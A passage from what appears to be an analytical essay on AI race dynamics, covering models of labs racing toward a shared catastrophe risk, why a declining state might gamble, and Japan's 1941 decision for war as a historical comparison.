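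Faster progress also doesn't have to widen the gap between rivals. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that improvements shared between organisations can make a whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case, the laggard's progress would accelerate along with the leader's. A laggard would become desperate if the leader could keep the feedback to itself, but neither this model nor the 9% estimate measures how much of it a leading state could keep.

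### Laboratories competing for a less decisive prize

The size and decisiveness of the prize also affect how fast rivals develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

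In this model, arriving first helps but isn't decisive. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time. A company that cares only about its average payoff values a 55% chance of the prize the same as 55% of the prize, so the model resembles the smooth curve more than the jump.

| Rules of the contest | Length of the transition (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
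|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, with arrival dates half as decisive | 29 | 49% |
| No reward for arriving early | 55 | 12% |
| One rule for all three companies | 69 | 6% |

The common rule, which sets the best pace for the three companies together, allows them to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, compared with 50% when they race. A smaller prize has much the same effect as a less decisive contest. If the prize is a quarter of what the companies are competing for and protecting, instead of half, they spend about 8% on research and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

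If the companies published every finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing a limit. No company could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each company's research would also move the whole industry closer to danger, so each would take account of the full risk it created instead of a third of it. Gan gives three reasons why real publication would have less effect: companies publish after a delay, which leaves them a head start; they keep some research private; and their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

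The figures of 18 months and 75% are model inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend the assumed 50%. When the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the contest accounts for less of the difference. Comparing the rows is therefore more informative than any single figure.

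No competitor is behind in this model, so it shows why a less winner-take-all contest might slow everyone down, but not why a laggard would stop gambling. States would find publication harder to accept than companies would. Publication would remove the laggard's disadvantage, and with it one reason to gamble, but the leader would have to give up its lead. A leading state that values its security more than its profits will probably refuse, unless it fears a desperate rival more than an equal one.

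### Gambling before the decline goes further

A state that expects its position to keep getting worse may prefer to gamble now, while it still has some chance of success, even if it is losing ground only gradually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an AI race could create uncertainty about the balance of power and fears that it was shifting. A state could have those fears without believing that any state will win the race outright.

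Suppose the laggard in the shared-prize example is one unit behind today and expects to be two units behind if it does nothing, which would give it an expected share of 26.4%. A gamble that permanently settles the balance, with today's average gap and the wider spread, would give it an expected share of 39.1%. The laggard should therefore accept a disaster risk of up to 33%, compared with 4% when the gap was stable. If having no share is worth 0.5, those limits fall to 9% and 1%.

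The laggard's payoff follows the same smooth curve as before, and the laggard still gains little from variance. Of the 12.7 percentage points that the gamble adds, 11.2 come from stopping the decline and only 1.5 from the wider spread of outcomes. A safer way to stop the decline would remove nearly all of the incentive to gamble. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise, just as nobody could enforce a promise to share the prize.

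Some scholars see Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 as a gamble of this kind. That July, Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States, which had supplied about four fifths of the oil Japan used, froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. The Japanese navy had enough oil in storage for about two years, or less if it had to fight. The Americans were also building a much larger fleet, and Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944.

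In November, Tojo Hideki, the prime minister, told a conference before the emperor that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it just sat tight. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the Americans to negotiate. They did not expect to conquer the United States. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988) that the leaders had spent months debating two alternatives that both seemed terrible to them, and had not rushed thoughtlessly into war.

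The attack was a gamble with no limit on how much Japan could lose. Japan lost its empire and about three million lives, counting the war it was already fighting in China. Its people would have been far better off if Japan had become a third-class nation.

One objection to this reading is that Japan's immediate danger was a sudden loss of oil with a known date, not slow decline. Its economy had grown rapidly before the war. Another objection is that Japan's leaders could have recovered the oil by making concessions, above all by withdrawing from China, which the army refused to do. They faced decline only if they kept pursuing an empire that their country lacked the resources to sustain. On this view, they gambled because they refused to give up that empire, which is closer to prospect theory than to a sensible calculation about the future.

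The historian Eri Hotta puts more weight on how the government worked. In *Japan 1941* (2013), she describes leaders who mostly doubted that Japan could win but were unwilling to take responsibility for backing down. A government study group had simulated the war that summer and predicted defeat. If Hotta is right, the leaders' own standing mattered at least as much as the country's, as it did for the German leaders of 1917.

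Japan is also an unusual case. The political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 episodes since 1870 in which a great power fell in the rankings, and reported in *Graceful Decline?* (2011) that the declining power cut its commitments in at least 11 of them. Britain, which the United States overtook in Ding's main example of successful diffusion, responded by settling its disputes with the Americans. In 1901 it agreed that they could build and control a canal across Central America. Britain could do this because it did not expect a stronger United States to destroy it. A declining state's willingness to gamble seems to depend on what it expects the rising state to do, just as a laggard's does in the race models.

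Sytsma's simulations suggest that a state losing ground in AI might have a reason to act early. In the simulations, the follower can restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains. If it adopts the strongest restrictions after the leader has become five times as rich, it prevents a 100-fold gap in 93% of runs on the accumulation route, but in only 12% of runs in which advances in AI research speed up further advances. Acting earlier raises the second figure to about 25%. A government that believed these results could conclude that waiting would reduce its chance of preventing such a gap, although Sytsma does not recommend any particular policy.

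For a state in slow decline, the gamble that makes the most sense is an attack on the rival's data centres or chip supply. Deploying an unsafe AI system would help that state only if the system worked well enough to close the gap, and it would not stop the leader from growing. The danger from gradual loss may therefore be sabotage and war more than careless AI development.

Export controls on chips are the closest parallel to the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, but they put China under less pressure. Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, a chip keeps working for years. China also makes chips of its own, and its regulators have steered companies away from some American ones.
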